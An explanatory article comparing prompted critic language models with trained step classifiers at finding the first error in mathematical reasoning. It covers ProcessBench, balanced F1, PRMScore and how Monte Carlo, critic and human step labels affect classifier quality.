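# Prompted critic language models versus trained step classifiers at locating reasoning errors

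## What are a prompted critic and a step classifier, and how are their answers scored?

Language models usually solve problems in mathematics, logic or science by writing out a chain of steps that ends in an answer. Any of these steps can be wrong, even when the final answer is right. For *ProcessBench*, Zheng, Zhang and colleagues (2024) had experts check model-written solutions to Olympiad-level problems from the Omni-MATH collection. The experts found a wrong step in 51.8% of the solutions that had a correct final answer.

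Locating a reasoning error means finding the first wrong step in a chain of reasoning. Developers want to automate this because they use step checks to reward models during training and to choose among candidate solutions. Pandit, Xu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Hard2Verify* that human experts cannot audit every solution a model produces in training.

A prompted critic is a general language model that receives the problem, the solution and an instruction to check the solution and name the first wrong step. It is not trained specifically for this task. A step classifier is a language model adapted to output a correctness score for each step. Researchers call it a discriminative process reward model, or PRM, because the score can serve as a training signal ("reward") and applies to the steps and not just the outcome ("process"). A trained critic falls between the two. It is a language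 model fine-tuned to write out a check of each step before judging it. *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (Pan, Liang and Lin, 2026) groups both kinds of critic as "generative" models because they give their verdicts as text.

### The task

ProcessBench is a set of 3,400 solutions in which experts marked the errors. The model being tested receives a problem and a solution split into steps s0, s1, …, s(n−1), which are usually paragraphs. It returns the index of the earliest wrong step, or −1 if every step is correct. Counting starts from 0, so "step 2" is the third step.

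Zheng and colleagues count a step as wrong if it contains a mathematical error (a bad calculation or a misapplied formula), an invalid deduction, or a misunderstood concept, or if it omits a condition or justification that the argument needs. Under the labelling instructions in *VersaPRM* (2025), a step also counts as bad if it is off-topic, leads to a dead end, or takes great effort to confirm. The same solution can therefore have different "first errors" in two datasets.

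Asking only for the first error avoids a dispute about how to judge the steps after it. Suppose a step gives x = 2 where the right value is x = 3. Later steps may follow the rules of algebra perfectly and still carry the wrong value forward. One competent judge could pass them as valid deductions and another could fail them as false statements, but both would identify the same step as the first error. Some later work sets a rule for the steps that follow. Pandit and colleagues fail any step that derives from an earlier mistake, and the critic prompt in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) contains the same rule.

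Which step is the first error can still be disputed. Reasoning models, which developers train to write a long chain of thought before answering, often try an approach, find that it fails and go back. *OPV* (2025) prompts the checker to count a step as correct if the solution later repairs it. A repaired slip then no longer counts as the first error, which changes the index the checker should report.

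Stopping at the first error predates ProcessBench. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju et al., 2023), the OpenAI paper behind much of the later work on step classifiers, trained its model on labels only up to and including the first incorrect step. This was partly to limit the annotators' work. When annotators can't look up the final answer, they already have to look for the first mistake to decide whether a solution is correct, so marking it adds little work.

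### How a step classifier works

A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position it computes an internal vector, and its last layer, the language-modelling head, turns that vector into probabilities for the next token. To build a step classifier, developers usually replace this head with a small scoring head. The rest of the network starts from its existing weights. In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) used a scoring head with two linear layers that output a single number. For ProcessBench, Zheng and colleagues trained a classifier whose head has two outputs, one for "correct" and one for "incorrect".

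The score that matters is the one at the last token of each step. At that position the network has processed the problem and every step so far, and nothing beyond. Zheng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Process Reward Models*, write the score of step t as

r_t = σ(f(x, s_1, …, s_t)),

where x is the problem, f is the network with its scoring head, and σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. (The survey counts steps from 1.) A single forward pass, meaning one run of the network over the whole text, yields the scores of all the steps at once.

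Training needs solutions with a label y_t for each step, 1 for right and 0 for wrong. The labels may come from human annotators, from another language model or from sampled continuations of the solution. The usual loss is binary cross-entropy:

loss = −y_t log r_t − (1 − y_t) log(1 − r_t).

A wrong step with a score of 0.9 adds 2.30 to the loss, while one with a score of 0.1 adds only 0.11. Training adjusts the weights to reduce the total, which pushes scores towards 1 on right steps and towards 0 on wrong ones.

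Zhang and colleagues also cut off each training solution after its first wrong step, because they thought the validity of later steps no longer mattered and might confuse the model. A classifier trained this way has no examples of how to score steps that follow an error. Pan and colleagues describe a related problem. The loss treats each step as a separate classification problem, so a model may give later steps high scores even though an early one was wrong. This is mostly harmless for locating the first error, since scores after the first low one don't affect the verdict.

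Lightman and colleagues trained the model to predict a label (positive, negative or neutral) as a single token after each step, so it did not need a new head. They used the probability of "positive" as the step's score. The neutral label covered steps that were correct but made no progress, or that were subtly misleading. The ProcessBench classifier was trained on the same human labels, with neutral steps counted as correct.

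To turn a classifier's scores into an answer, the experimenter sets a threshold below which a step counts as wrong. A short script then returns the index of the first step that scores below the threshold, or −1 if there is none. For classifiers with two outputs, the natural threshold is 0.5, because below it "incorrect" is the more likely label. For classifiers that output a bare score, the experimenter has to choose the threshold.

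Zheng and colleagues had to choose a threshold for two classifiers from the developer Skywork. They took the one that worked best on grade-school problems (the GSM8K subset of ProcessBench) and kept it for the harder subsets. To see how much this lowered the scores, they also tested each subset with its own best threshold. On the 0-to-100 measure defined below, the larger Skywork model's score rose from 53.6 to 54.4 on MATH, a set of competition problems, and from 22.9 to 27.1 on the harder OlympiadBench. These gains are small, so a badly placed threshold explains little of that model's weakness on hard problems. The retuned scores are also upper limits, because finding the best threshold for a subset requires the correct answers to the test itself.

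### How a prompted critic works

A prompted critic keeps its language-modelling head and gives its verdict as text. The experimenter numbers the paragraphs of the solution, places them after the problem, and tells the model to check them one by one and return the index of the earliest error, or −1 if there is none. The model writes out its check and puts the index in a box, as it would the final answer to a problem, and a script then extracts the index.

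A prompted critic involves no training or threshold, but its prompt varies between papers. The *OPV* prompt includes instructions to repeat each step before checking it, so as not to miss detail, and a suggestion to build counterexamples to suspicious claims. In *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, the critic labels every paragraph 1 or 0, and the first 0 gives the location of the error. The *VersaPRM* prompt includes the correct answer and a reference explanation because *VersaPRM* uses it to label training data, whereas a critic tested on ProcessBench gets only the problem and the solution to be checked.

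Pandit and colleagues compared the two output formats on the same solutions. When they derived the first error from a full set of step labels instead of asking for the index directly, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro rose from 52.5 to 62.8 (on the same measure as above) and that of ByteDance's Seed-OSS-36B fell from 45.2 to 33.6. They advise testing both formats for each model. A critic's score therefore also depends on a chosen setting, its output format, and changing the format can affect the score more than moving the Skywork threshold does.

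A language model's output also varies from run to run if the software picks tokens at random according to their probabilities. Experimenters can avoid this variation with greedy decoding, in which the software always picks the most probable next token and produces a single critique. Or they can use majority voting, sampling several critiques of the same solution and taking the most common verdict. Zheng and colleagues report their main results for open models with a vote over eight samples.

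A critic reads the entire solution before it starts writing, whereas the usual left-to-right classifier scores each step using only the text up to that step. The *OPV* rule about repaired mistakes therefore makes sense for a critic, but the classifier cannot follow it because it scores the mistake before it reaches the repair.

### One solution through both

ProcessBench contains the problem "find the integer n between 0 and 180 such that cos n° = cos 568°", with a solution by Qwen2-7B-Instruct, a small model from 2024. The table shows the solution. The scores in the last column are invented to illustrate how a classifier's output becomes a verdict.

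| Paragraph | Claim | Status | Illustrative score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Cosine repeats every 360° | Right | 0.98 |
| 1 | 568° − 360° = 208°, so cos 568° = cos 208° | Right | 0.95 |
| 2 | cos x = cos(180° − x), so cos 208° = cos(−28°) | Wrong | 0.12 |
| 3 | Cosine is an even function, so cos(−28°) = cos 28° | True, but rests on paragraph 2 | 0.74 |

The correct identity is cos(180° − x) = −cos x. Paragraph 2 drops the minus sign: cos 208° is about −0.88, while cos(−28°) is about +0.88. This error leads towards n = 28, but the answer is 152. Paragraph 3 shows why the later steps are hard to judge, because its statement about cosine is correct.

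With a threshold of 0.5, the first score below the threshold is 0.12, for paragraph 2, so the verdict is 2. The 0.74 that follows does not affect the verdict. If the threshold were 0.1, no score would fall below it, so the verdict would be −1 and the error would be missed. At 0.97, the script would stop at paragraph 1 and return 1, which correctly marks the solution as flawed but gives the wrong location.

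Zheng and colleagues print the critique produced by QwQ-32B-Preview, an open reasoning model that Alibaba's Qwen team released in November 2024. The critique restates the problem, accepts paragraph 0, and accepts paragraph 1 after redoing the subtraction. At paragraph 2 it checks the claimed symmetry against identities that might support it: that cosine is even, that cos(360° − x) = cos x, and that cos(180° + x) = −cos x. None of them gives the claim. It then tries x = 30° and finds that cos 30° is √3/2 but cos 150° is −√3/2, so the claim is false. The critique gives the correct identity and ends with a boxed 2, without working out n.

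Both methods arrive at the experts' label, but the classifier's score of 0.12 doesn't explain what is wrong with paragraph 2. Pan and colleagues list this opacity first among the weaknesses of discriminative models. A reader can verify the critic's test at 30° in a few seconds. The benchmark compares only the index, so a critic that returned 2 for a bad reason would get the same credit.

### Balanced F1

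The scoring starts with two percentages. Error accuracy, a, is the share of flawed solutions for which the checker returns exactly the right index. A near miss earns nothing. Correct accuracy, b, is the share of sound solutions for which it returns −1. Balanced F1 is their harmonic mean:

balanced F1 = 2ab / (a + b).

The harmonic mean is useful here because it stays close to the smaller of its two numbers. For example, Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, a small model specialised in mathematics, passes 100% of the sound solutions in the GSM8K subset when used as a prompted critic, but locates only 15.5% of the errors. It outputs "all correct" far too readily. The ordinary average of the two figures is 57.8, while the harmonic mean is 2 × 15.5 × 100 / 115.5 = 26.8.

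The table also includes a model with the opposite fault and a hypothetical checker that always returns −1. The plain accuracy column shows the share of all 400 verdicts that are right, calculated using the GSM8K subset's counts of 207 flawed and 193 sound solutions.

| Checker on GSM8K | Error accuracy | Correct accuracy | Plain accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always returns −1 | 0 | 100 | 48.3 | 0 |
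| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct | 15.5 | 100.0 | 56.3 | 26.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 44.4 | 6.2 | 26.0 | 10.9 |

Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct finds nearly three times as many errors as the Qwen model, but it also reports errors in almost every sound solution, so its error reports are weak evidence that a solution is flawed. Another problem with plain accuracy is that it depends on how many flawed solutions are in the test. On the Omni-MATH subset, where 759 of 1,000 solutions are flawed, the accuracy of the checker that always returns −1 would drop from 48.3% to 24.1% without any change in its behaviour, while its balanced F1 would stay at zero.

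ProcessBench calls the measure "F1", but the usual F1 combines recall, the share of real positives that a classifier catches, with precision, the share of its alarms that are real. Pandit and colleagues introduced the name "balanced F1" to distinguish the two. They also take 50 as the score of random guessing, which is fair for a yes-or-no judgement but much too high for locating an error. A guesser that returns −1 half the time and otherwise picks one of nine steps at random would score 10, so a model scoring in the thirties on this task is weak but above chance.

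Papers report a model's overall ProcessBench score as the unweighted average of its balanced F1 scores on the benchmark's four subsets: GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH.

### PRMScore

The other common measure comes from Song, Su and colleagues (2025), in *PRMBench*, who built a benchmark with a right-or-wrong label on every step, including those after the first error. "Wrong" is also a broader notion there, since it takes in redundant steps and circular arguments. Each step is a separate test item. PRMScore combines two F1 scores of the usual kind:

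PRMScore = ½ × F1 on wrong steps + ½ × F1 on right steps.

For the F1 on wrong steps, a positive is a wrong step, so precision is the share of flagged steps that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong steps that the checker flags. For the F1 on right steps, a positive is a right step. Song and colleagues write the formula with two unspecified weights. *MPBench* (2025), which extends the idea to problems with images, sets both weights to 0.5 by default. *MedPRMBench* (2026), a medical benchmark, also uses 0.5 for each and attributes the same definition to PRMBench.

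Balanced F1 on ProcessBench scores whole solutions, with one exact location to find in each, while PRMScore scores individual steps. A checker can do well on PRMScore while often missing the first wrong step, so detailed PRMBench results, such as those in *Process Reward Models Meet Planning* (2026), list accuracy on that step separately.

PRMScore also penalizes a checker far less than balanced F1 does for passing every step. PRMBench solutions have 13.4 steps on average, of which 2.1 are wrong. A checker that approves every step would get an F1 of 0 on the wrong steps and about 91 on the right ones, for a PRMScore of about 46. Real classifiers come close to this. RLHFlow-PRM-Deepseek-8B, an open step classifier, correctly passes 95.0% of right steps on PRMBench and catches 13.0% of wrong ones. Its PRMScore is 54.2, while the harmonic mean of those two percentages is 22.9. A checker that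 misses most errors can therefore have a PRMScore in the fifties, so PRMScore cannot be compared directly with balanced F1.

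## What did the first large comparison find?

Before ProcessBench appeared in December 2024, the evidence suggested that prompting was a poor way to locate reasoning errors and that a trained classifier might do better. In 2023, Jie Huang and colleagues reported that language models often changed right answers to wrong ones when they reviewed their own reasoning. In *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2023), Tyen, Mansoor and colleagues looked for the cause by testing separately whether models could find a mistake and whether they could fix one.

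The dataset, BIG-Bench Mistake, contains 2,186 solutions by PaLM 2 Unicorn, a large Google model. The solutions cover five artificial tasks: sorting words, tracking objects as they change places, logical deduction, multi-step arithmetic, and "Dyck languages", which involve closing brackets in the right order. For four of the tasks, at least three people with no special expertise marked the first mistake in each solution, and they agreed almost perfectly. A program did most of the labelling for the bracket task.

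Tyen and colleagues tried three kinds of prompt on these solutions. The first asked directly for the location of the mistake, the second asked for a yes or no on every step, and the third asked for a written check of every step. GPT-4, the best of five models, gave the right answer for 39.8% of the solutions with the direct prompt, 52.9% with yes-or-no questions and 43.4% with written checks. These are plain accuracies on a set made up mostly of flawed solutions, so they understate the problem of false alarms. Models passed far fewer of the sound solutions when they had to write a check of every step. Tyen and colleagues suspected that each extra judgement gave the model another chance to report an error that wasn't there.

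Fixing mistakes went much better than finding them, which was the bottleneck. When the experimenters gave PaLM 2 the true location of the mistake and had it redo the solution from there, it corrected between 18% and 44% of the wrong answers, depending on the task, and made at most 11% of the right ones wrong.

As a possible remedy, they fine-tuned PaLM 2 Otter, a much smaller model than Unicorn, to find mistakes. They tested it on each of the five tasks after training it only on the other four. It beat Unicorn on four of the five. The table compares its accuracy with that of Unicorn, GPT-4 and o3, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2025. The o3 figures come from von Recum, Girrbach and Akata (2026), who ran newer models on the same data in *Are Reasoning LLMs Robust to Interventions on Their Chain-of-Thought?*

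| Task | Small classifier | Unicorn, asked directly | Unicorn, best of three prompts | GPT-4, asked directly | o3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word sorting | 22.3 | 11.7 | 16.3 | 35.0 | 64.3 |
| Tracking objects | 37.7 | 18.0 | 55.7 | 62.3 | 92.0 |
| Logical deduction | 6.0 | 6.7 | 38.0 | 40.7 | 82.7 |
| Multi-step arithmetic | 26.0 | 22.0 | 23.7 | 44.0 | 91.0 |
| Dyck languages | 33.6 | 11.0 | 17.9 | 17.1 | 88.7 |

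The classifier's advantage over Unicorn was smaller than Tyen and colleagues' results suggest, because they compared the two only under the direct prompt. Against Unicorn's best prompt for each task, the classifier won on three of the five tasks, and against GPT-4 it won only on brackets. Unicorn was also checking its own solutions, which the researchers warned could bias its score. They estimated from simulations that a checker must be right about 60–70% of the time for its verdicts to be useful for correction, and their classifier fell well short of that on every task.

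The paper's title says that language models cannot find reasoning errors. That was a reasonable claim for the models of 2023, but it no longer holds for the strongest reasoning models, as the o3 column shows. But not all reasoning models do well. Von Recum and colleagues measured R1-Distill-Llama-70B at 25.0% on logical deduction, below GPT-4.

### How ProcessBench was built

Developers of step classifiers rarely tested them on locating errors. They usually reported best-of-N results, in which another model writes N solutions, the classifier picks the one it scores highest, and the developer counts how often the pick has the right answer. Zheng and colleagues objected that these results give little detail about how well a classifier judges individual steps and depend heavily on the model that writes the solutions. Existing step-labelled data was of limited use for a direct test. Zheng and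 colleagues counted only 90 suitable complete test solutions in PRM800K, the set of human step labels from Lightman and colleagues.

ProcessBench uses problems from the public test sets of GSM8K, MATH, OlympiadBench and Omni-MATH, which run from grade-school arithmetic to Olympiad problems. Twelve open models from the Qwen and Llama families wrote the solutions. The models had between 1.5 billion and 72 billion parameters (the numbers that training adjusts); the "7B" or "72B" in a model's name gives this count. Zheng and colleagues left the weaker models out of the two Olympiad-level subsets.

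Some models split their solutions into many short paragraphs and others into a few long ones, so "the first wrong paragraph" would have covered different amounts of reasoning in different solutions. Zheng and colleagues therefore asked Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct to insert new paragraph breaks without changing the text. It altered the content in fewer than 0.5% of cases, and they removed any solution whose final answer had changed.

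They then chose equal numbers of solutions with right and wrong final answers: 200 of each for GSM8K and 500 of each for the other three subsets. The experts found wrong steps in many of the solutions with right answers: 3.5% on GSM8K, 18.8% on MATH, 32.2% on OlympiadBench and more than half on Omni-MATH. As a result, the final benchmark of 3,400 solutions is unbalanced, with 2,221 flawed and 1,179 sound.

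The annotators had doctoral-level training in mathematics and had to pass an examination first. They still hesitated over Olympiad problems they weren't sure how to solve, so Zheng and colleagues gave them the reference solutions, which the models under test did not receive.

Three experts judged each solution independently. If they disagreed, a fourth and then a fifth joined until three agreed. If no three of the five agreed, the solution was dropped. About 30% of solutions were lost during annotation. Among those that remained, the first three experts had all agreed on only 47.8% of the flawed Omni-MATH solutions, compared with 95.9% of the error-free GSM8K solutions.

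Zheng and colleagues note that, as a result, some labels may be wrong, especially on Olympiad-level problems, and the discarded solutions may have included the hardest cases. ProcessBench therefore tests checkers on errors that several experts could agree on when they had the answer. We can learn little from it about errors whose location is debatable. Neither limit could plausibly explain 30-point gaps between checkers, but label noise matters more as scores approach the maximum.

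### The best critics won

Zheng and colleagues tested six step classifiers and 19 prompted critics. The table gives balanced F1 for nine of them. The scores are from 2024, and all of these models are now old.

| Checker | Type | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Math-Shepherd-PRM-7B | Classifier | 47.9 | 29.5 | 24.8 | 23.8 | 31.5 |
| Skywork-PRM-7B | Classifier | 70.8 | 53.6 | 22.9 | 21.0 | 42.1 |
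| Qwen2.5-Math-7B-PRM800K | Classifier | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Critic | 10.9 | 5.1 | 2.8 | 1.6 | 5.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Critic | 36.5 | 36.6 | 29.7 | 27.4 | 32.6 |
| Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct | Critic | 76.2 | 61.8 | 54.6 | 52.2 | 61.2 |
| GPT-4o | Critic | 79.2 | 63.6 | 51.4 | 53.5 | 61.9 |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | Critic | 88.0 | 78.7 | 57.8 | 61.3 | 71.5 |
| o1-mini | Critic | 93.2 | 88.9 | 87.2 | 82.4 | 87.9 |

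The strongest classifier, which Zheng and colleagues had trained themselves on PRM800K, scored 56.5. OpenAI's small reasoning model o1-mini beat it by 31 points. QwQ-32B-Preview, the best open critic, beat it by 15 points with a vote over eight critiques, but averaged only about 49 with a single greedy critique.

The critics did not consistently beat the classifiers. Only five of the 19 critics scored above 56.5: the four strongest in the table and Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, which scored 58.0. Six critics scored below Math-Shepherd, the weakest classifier.

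Prompting alone did not make small models useful checkers. On GSM8K, weak critics tended either to reject sound solutions or to miss errors, and both faults were more extreme on Omni-MATH. There, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct accepted only 0.8% of the sound solutions, while Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct, a programming model, accepted 98.3% of them but located only 0.9% of the errors.

Zheng and colleagues tested Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct as a prompted critic and also trained it on human step labels to make their classifier. It scored 19.9 when prompted and 56.5 after training. No critic with 7 or 8 billion parameters came near 56.5. The critics that scored higher than the classifier were much larger models, reasoning models, or proprietary models of undisclosed size, such as GPT-4o and o1-mini.

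Two features of the set-up could have biased the results. First, ten of the twelve models that wrote the solutions also appeared as critics, so some critics were partly judging their own work. This doesn't affect the three highest scores, because o1-mini, QwQ-32B-Preview and GPT-4o wrote none of the solutions. Second, the Qwen team made both the benchmark and the leading open critic. But a competitor's model scored highest, and the human labels make it hard to favour one checker over another.

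### What happened on harder problems

Every classifier in the table scored lower as the problems got harder, but the size of the drop varied widely. On Omni-MATH, Skywork-PRM-7B kept only 30% of its GSM8K score and Math-Shepherd kept 50%. The classifier trained on PRM800K kept 65%, close to the 68–70% for Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, GPT-4o and QwQ-32B-Preview. o1-mini kept 88%.

Error accuracy and correct accuracy show that the trained classifiers failed in different ways. On OlympiadBench, Skywork-PRM-7B located 17.9% of the errors and passed 31.9% of the sound solutions. It flagged many steps, but mostly the wrong ones. Math-Shepherd was more lenient on Omni-MATH, where it located 14.2% of the errors and passed 73.0% of the sound solutions. The PRM800K classifier located 29.8% of the errors there and passed 86.3% of the sound solutions. GPT-4o had a higher balanced F1 than the PRM800K classifier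 and located 45.2% of the errors, but it passed only 65.6% of the sound solutions, so it could be the worse choice for someone who mainly wants to avoid false alarms.

Zheng and colleagues blamed the labels used to train most of the open classifiers. Math-Shepherd was trained on Monte Carlo step labels. To label a step, a model continues the solution from that step several times, and the step gets a good label if the continuations often reach the right answer. These labels depend on the model that writes the continuations, so they may not carry over to other models' solutions. They also rely on a correct final answer as evidence that the steps are correct, and the experts' labels show that this evidence is weak on hard problems.

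The PRM800K classifier supports this explanation, since it learned from human labels and its performance fell much less on hard problems. Like the Skywork classifiers, it started from a Qwen2.5-Math model, so model family can't explain its lead over them. The classifiers still differ in more than their labels, but the result does show that a step classifier can avoid a steep fall on hard problems.

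Zheng and colleagues offered a different reason for the critics' advantage: a critic can reason at length before judging a step, while a classifier has to score it in one pass. Their experiment did not isolate this effect, because the strongest critics also differed from the classifiers in size and training.

### Scores since 2024

Open reasoning models soon improved on QwQ-32B-Preview. In *Scaling Evaluation-Time Compute with Reasoning Models as Evaluators* (2025), the full release of QwQ-32B scored 74.5 with a single critique of the whole solution. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B scored 75.5 with the same method, and 82.8 when it checked each step separately and its judgments were combined by vote.

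By then the classifiers had improved too. The 72B classifier that Zhang and colleagues released in 2025 scores 78.3, which is higher than both single-critique results but lower than the 82.8. But *Efficient Process Reward Model Training via Active Learning* (2025) reports that QwQ-32B outscored every classifier in its comparison, including the 72B ones. The gap is small enough that how the critic is run can decide which approach scores higher.

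Later in 2025, *Foundational Automatic Evaluators* reported scores of 84.6 for OpenAI's GPT-5, 83.5 for its open model gpt-oss-120B and 82.1 for the small GPT-5-nano. *LSR-Ben* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models with their thinking mode on. Gemini-3.8-flash scored 84.4, DeepSeek-V3.2 scored 81.0 and GPT-5.5 scored 80.1.

None of these scores reaches the 87.9 that o1-mini got in 2024, but o1-mini was probably not better at mathematics than the other models. The papers used different prompts and sampling, so gaps of a few points are difficult to interpret, and some of the remaining "errors" may be mistakes in the labels.

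ProcessBench still separates weak critics from strong ones, but it barely separates strong reasoning models from each other. Sun and colleagues measured 54.1 for the small model Qwen3-4B with thinking off, 30 points below Gemini-3.8-flash with thinking on. GPT-5 leads GPT-5-nano by 2.5 points on average, and on Omni-MATH, the hardest subset, GPT-5-nano is ahead by 77.1 to 76.9, a difference that can come from one or two solutions.

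*OPV* helps show where the remaining difficulty lies by scoring each verdict in three ways: whether it named the exact step containing the error, whether it came within one step, and whether it only recognised that the solution was flawed. The table shows accuracy on ProcessBench with a vote over eight samples and no reference answer. These figures are not balanced F1, so they can't be compared with the scores above.

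| Checker | Exact step | Within one step | Flawed or sound |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120B, prompted | 84.7 | 90.4 | 96.2 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528, prompted | 83.2 | 89.3 | 96.0 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B, step classifier | 76.7 | 83.9 | 91.2 |

Telling flawed solutions from sound ones is nearly solved on this benchmark, for both the classifier and the critics. Scores are lower for naming the exact step where the error occurs, but counting a neighbouring step as right closes about half of that gap. Some of these near misses are presumably mistakes by the checker. Others may be disputes about where an error begins, given how often the first three experts disagreed.

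*OPV* attributes the high scores to the age of the solutions, which came from models that did not reason at length before answering. Such models tend to make more elementary errors than newer ones. ProcessBench also contains only problems with a checkable final answer, and no open-ended proofs. *Reasoning Jury* (2026) adds that contamination is a risk, because the problems come from well-known public test sets. A model may have seen them in training and can score well partly by recall. On a harder benchmark that Pandit and colleagues built from recent problems and frontier models' solutions, the 72B classifier's score drops from 78.3 to 37.3.

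## Can better training data bring step classifiers level with critics?

Most of the step classifiers that did badly on ProcessBench in 2024 were trained on Monte Carlo step labels. Developers liked these labels because they require no annotators, only problems with known answers and a model that can attempt them. The Qwen team labelled six to eight solutions to each of about 500,000 problems this way, and the 7B classifier trained on them scored 40.2. Training on the much smaller human-labelled PRM800K gave 56.5. Zhang and colleagues investigated the reasons for this difference.

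### How Monte Carlo labelling works

A Monte Carlo label depends on how often a model reaches the known answer when it continues the solution from a given step. Zhang and colleagues used eight continuations per step and derived two kinds of label. The soft label is the share of continuations that reach the known answer, and the hard label marks the step as right if at least one does.

The cosine problem described earlier, whose answer is 152, shows what can go wrong. The counts in this table are invented.

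| Paragraph | Status | Continuations that reach 152 | Soft label | Hard label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Right | 8 of 8 | 1.000 | Right |
| 1 | Right | 7 of 8 | 0.875 | Right |
| 2 | Wrong | 3 of 8 | 0.375 | Right |
| 3 | True, but rests on paragraph 2 | 0 of 8 | 0.000 | Wrong |

Three continuations correct the missing minus sign, perhaps after checking the values numerically, and reach 152, so paragraph 2 gets the hard label "right". No continuation from paragraph 3 reaches 152, so paragraph 3 is labelled the first error. A classifier trained on this solution learns to approve the faulty step in paragraph 2 and reject the true statement about cosines in paragraph 3.

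A stricter rule, such as requiring more than half of the continuations to succeed, would fix this example. But when Zhang and colleagues tried cut-offs from 1/8 to 7/8, performance got worse as the cut-off rose. Hard problems are a likely reason. Suppose the model reaches the right answer only 5% of the time from a good step. All eight continuations then fail 66% of the time (0.95⁸), so even the most lenient rule usually marks the step as wrong, and a stricter rule would reject more good steps.

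Sampling more continuations doesn't solve the problem either. Although fewer good steps are mislabeled as wrong, a bad step is more likely to get a hard label of "correct", because one successful continuation is enough. If the model repairs a certain wrong step 10% of the time, the chance that at least one continuation succeeds is 57% with eight continuations and 97% with 32.

*Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning* (Xie, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared hard labels with human judgements on a test portion of PRM800K. The labels matched the human judgements on 61.0% to 66.5% of steps across seven Qwen models. Larger models had no clear advantage. A 1.5B mathematics model reached 65.5% agreement and a 32B general model 63.1%.

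### A right step and a reachable answer

Whether a step is right depends only on the problem and the reasoning so far. A Monte Carlo label estimates a different quantity:

V(x, s_1, …, s_t) = P(the final answer is right | x, s_1, …, s_t, and model M writes the rest).

This probability, called a value function in reinforcement learning, also depends on M. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (2026) notes that researchers sometimes call value functions "process reward models" too, which makes the two easy to confuse. A value function helps decide which of several unfinished solutions to continue, where an error that the model will probably correct does little harm. Locating that error, however, requires knowing whether the step itself is correct.

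Ding, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *SCAN*, produced Monte Carlo labels for the ProcessBench solutions and compared them with the experts' labels. Some labels placed the error too early because the model could not finish the solution even from correct steps. This happened mostly on problems that the model rarely solved from scratch. Others placed the error too late because the model could correct it at first and failed only after further mistakes had accumulated. For Qwen2.5-Math-7B-Instruct, the late labels were concentrated on problems it usually solved. A more capable model therefore produces fewer early labels but can produce more late ones, which may be why larger models did not help Xie and colleagues. Most of the late labels were close to the true location of the error.

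The confusion is clearest in solutions that contain a wrong step but end in the right answer. ProcessBench has 259 of these in its Omni-MATH subset. Zhang and colleagues found that a classifier trained on the Math-Shepherd labels located the error in 1.2% of them, while the classifier trained on PRM800K located it in 28.2%.

Best-of-N tests had hidden this weakness because they only check the final answer of the chosen solution. When Zhang and colleagues used classifiers to pick one of eight solutions, the one trained on their Monte Carlo labels scored 65.9%, compared with 64.9% for the one trained on human labels. Several open classifiers, including Math-Shepherd and Skywork-PRM-7B, gave their lowest score to the last step in more than 40% of solutions. The last step usually contains the answer, so these classifiers were partly scoring the answer rather than the reasoning.

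### Three sources of labels

To compare label sources, Zhang and colleagues trained classifiers on Monte Carlo labels, on labels from a prompted critic, and on human labels. The critic, Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct, checked every step of the same 860,000 solutions that had received Monte Carlo labels. The table gives balanced F1 on ProcessBench.

| Source of labels | Solutions | GSM8K | MATH | OlympiadBench | Omni-MATH | Average |
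|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Monte Carlo (Math-Shepherd data) | 440,000 | 62.5 | 31.6 | 13.7 | 7.7 | 28.9 |
| Monte Carlo (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 74.0 | 47.3 | 19.4 | 19.8 | 40.1 |
| Prompted critic (Qwen team's data) | 860,000 | 60.9 | 49.5 | 39.4 | 36.1 | 46.5 |
| Humans (PRM800K) | 264,000 | 68.2 | 62.6 | 50.7 | 44.3 | 56.5 |

The two middle rows give the cleanest comparison because only their labels differ. Monte Carlo labels worked better on grade-school problems, where a model's continuations are usually reliable, but the critic's labels scored about twice as high on the two hardest subsets. Human labels did best, by 10 points, with less than a third of the data. However, the human-labelled set, PRM800K, also contains different solutions, so the labels may not explain the whole lead.

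On OlympiadBench, the classifier trained on the Qwen team's Monte Carlo labels located 12.7% of the errors and passed only 41.3% of the sound solutions. It both missed errors and raised false alarms, as expected from labels that err in both directions. The classifier trained on the critic's labels located 24.7% of the errors and passed 97.1% of the sound solutions. The critic was also lenient when tested directly, locating 38.7% of the errors and passing 92.6% of the sound solutions. The classifier trained on its labels reproduced this leniency and scored 15 points below the critic's average of 61.2.

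### Consensus filtering

Zhang and colleagues then combined the two automatic sources, keeping a solution for training only if the Monte Carlo labels and the prompted critic put the first error at the same step. In the cosine example, the Monte Carlo labels put the first error in paragraph 3. If the critic correctly put it in paragraph 2, the solution would be dropped.

This filter kept about 40% of the 860,000 solutions. At that scale, the classifier trained on the remaining solutions did much better than the one trained on all the Monte Carlo labels, but only about as well as the one trained on all the critic's labels.

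The large gain came with more data. In a second run, the filter reduced three million solutions to 1.5 million. Ding and colleagues list the same size for the training set of the released 7B classifier. Hard and soft labels performed about equally before filtering, but hard labels were clearly better afterwards, and the final models used them. Zhang and colleagues didn't separate the effect of the extra data from that of a wider mix of solutions.

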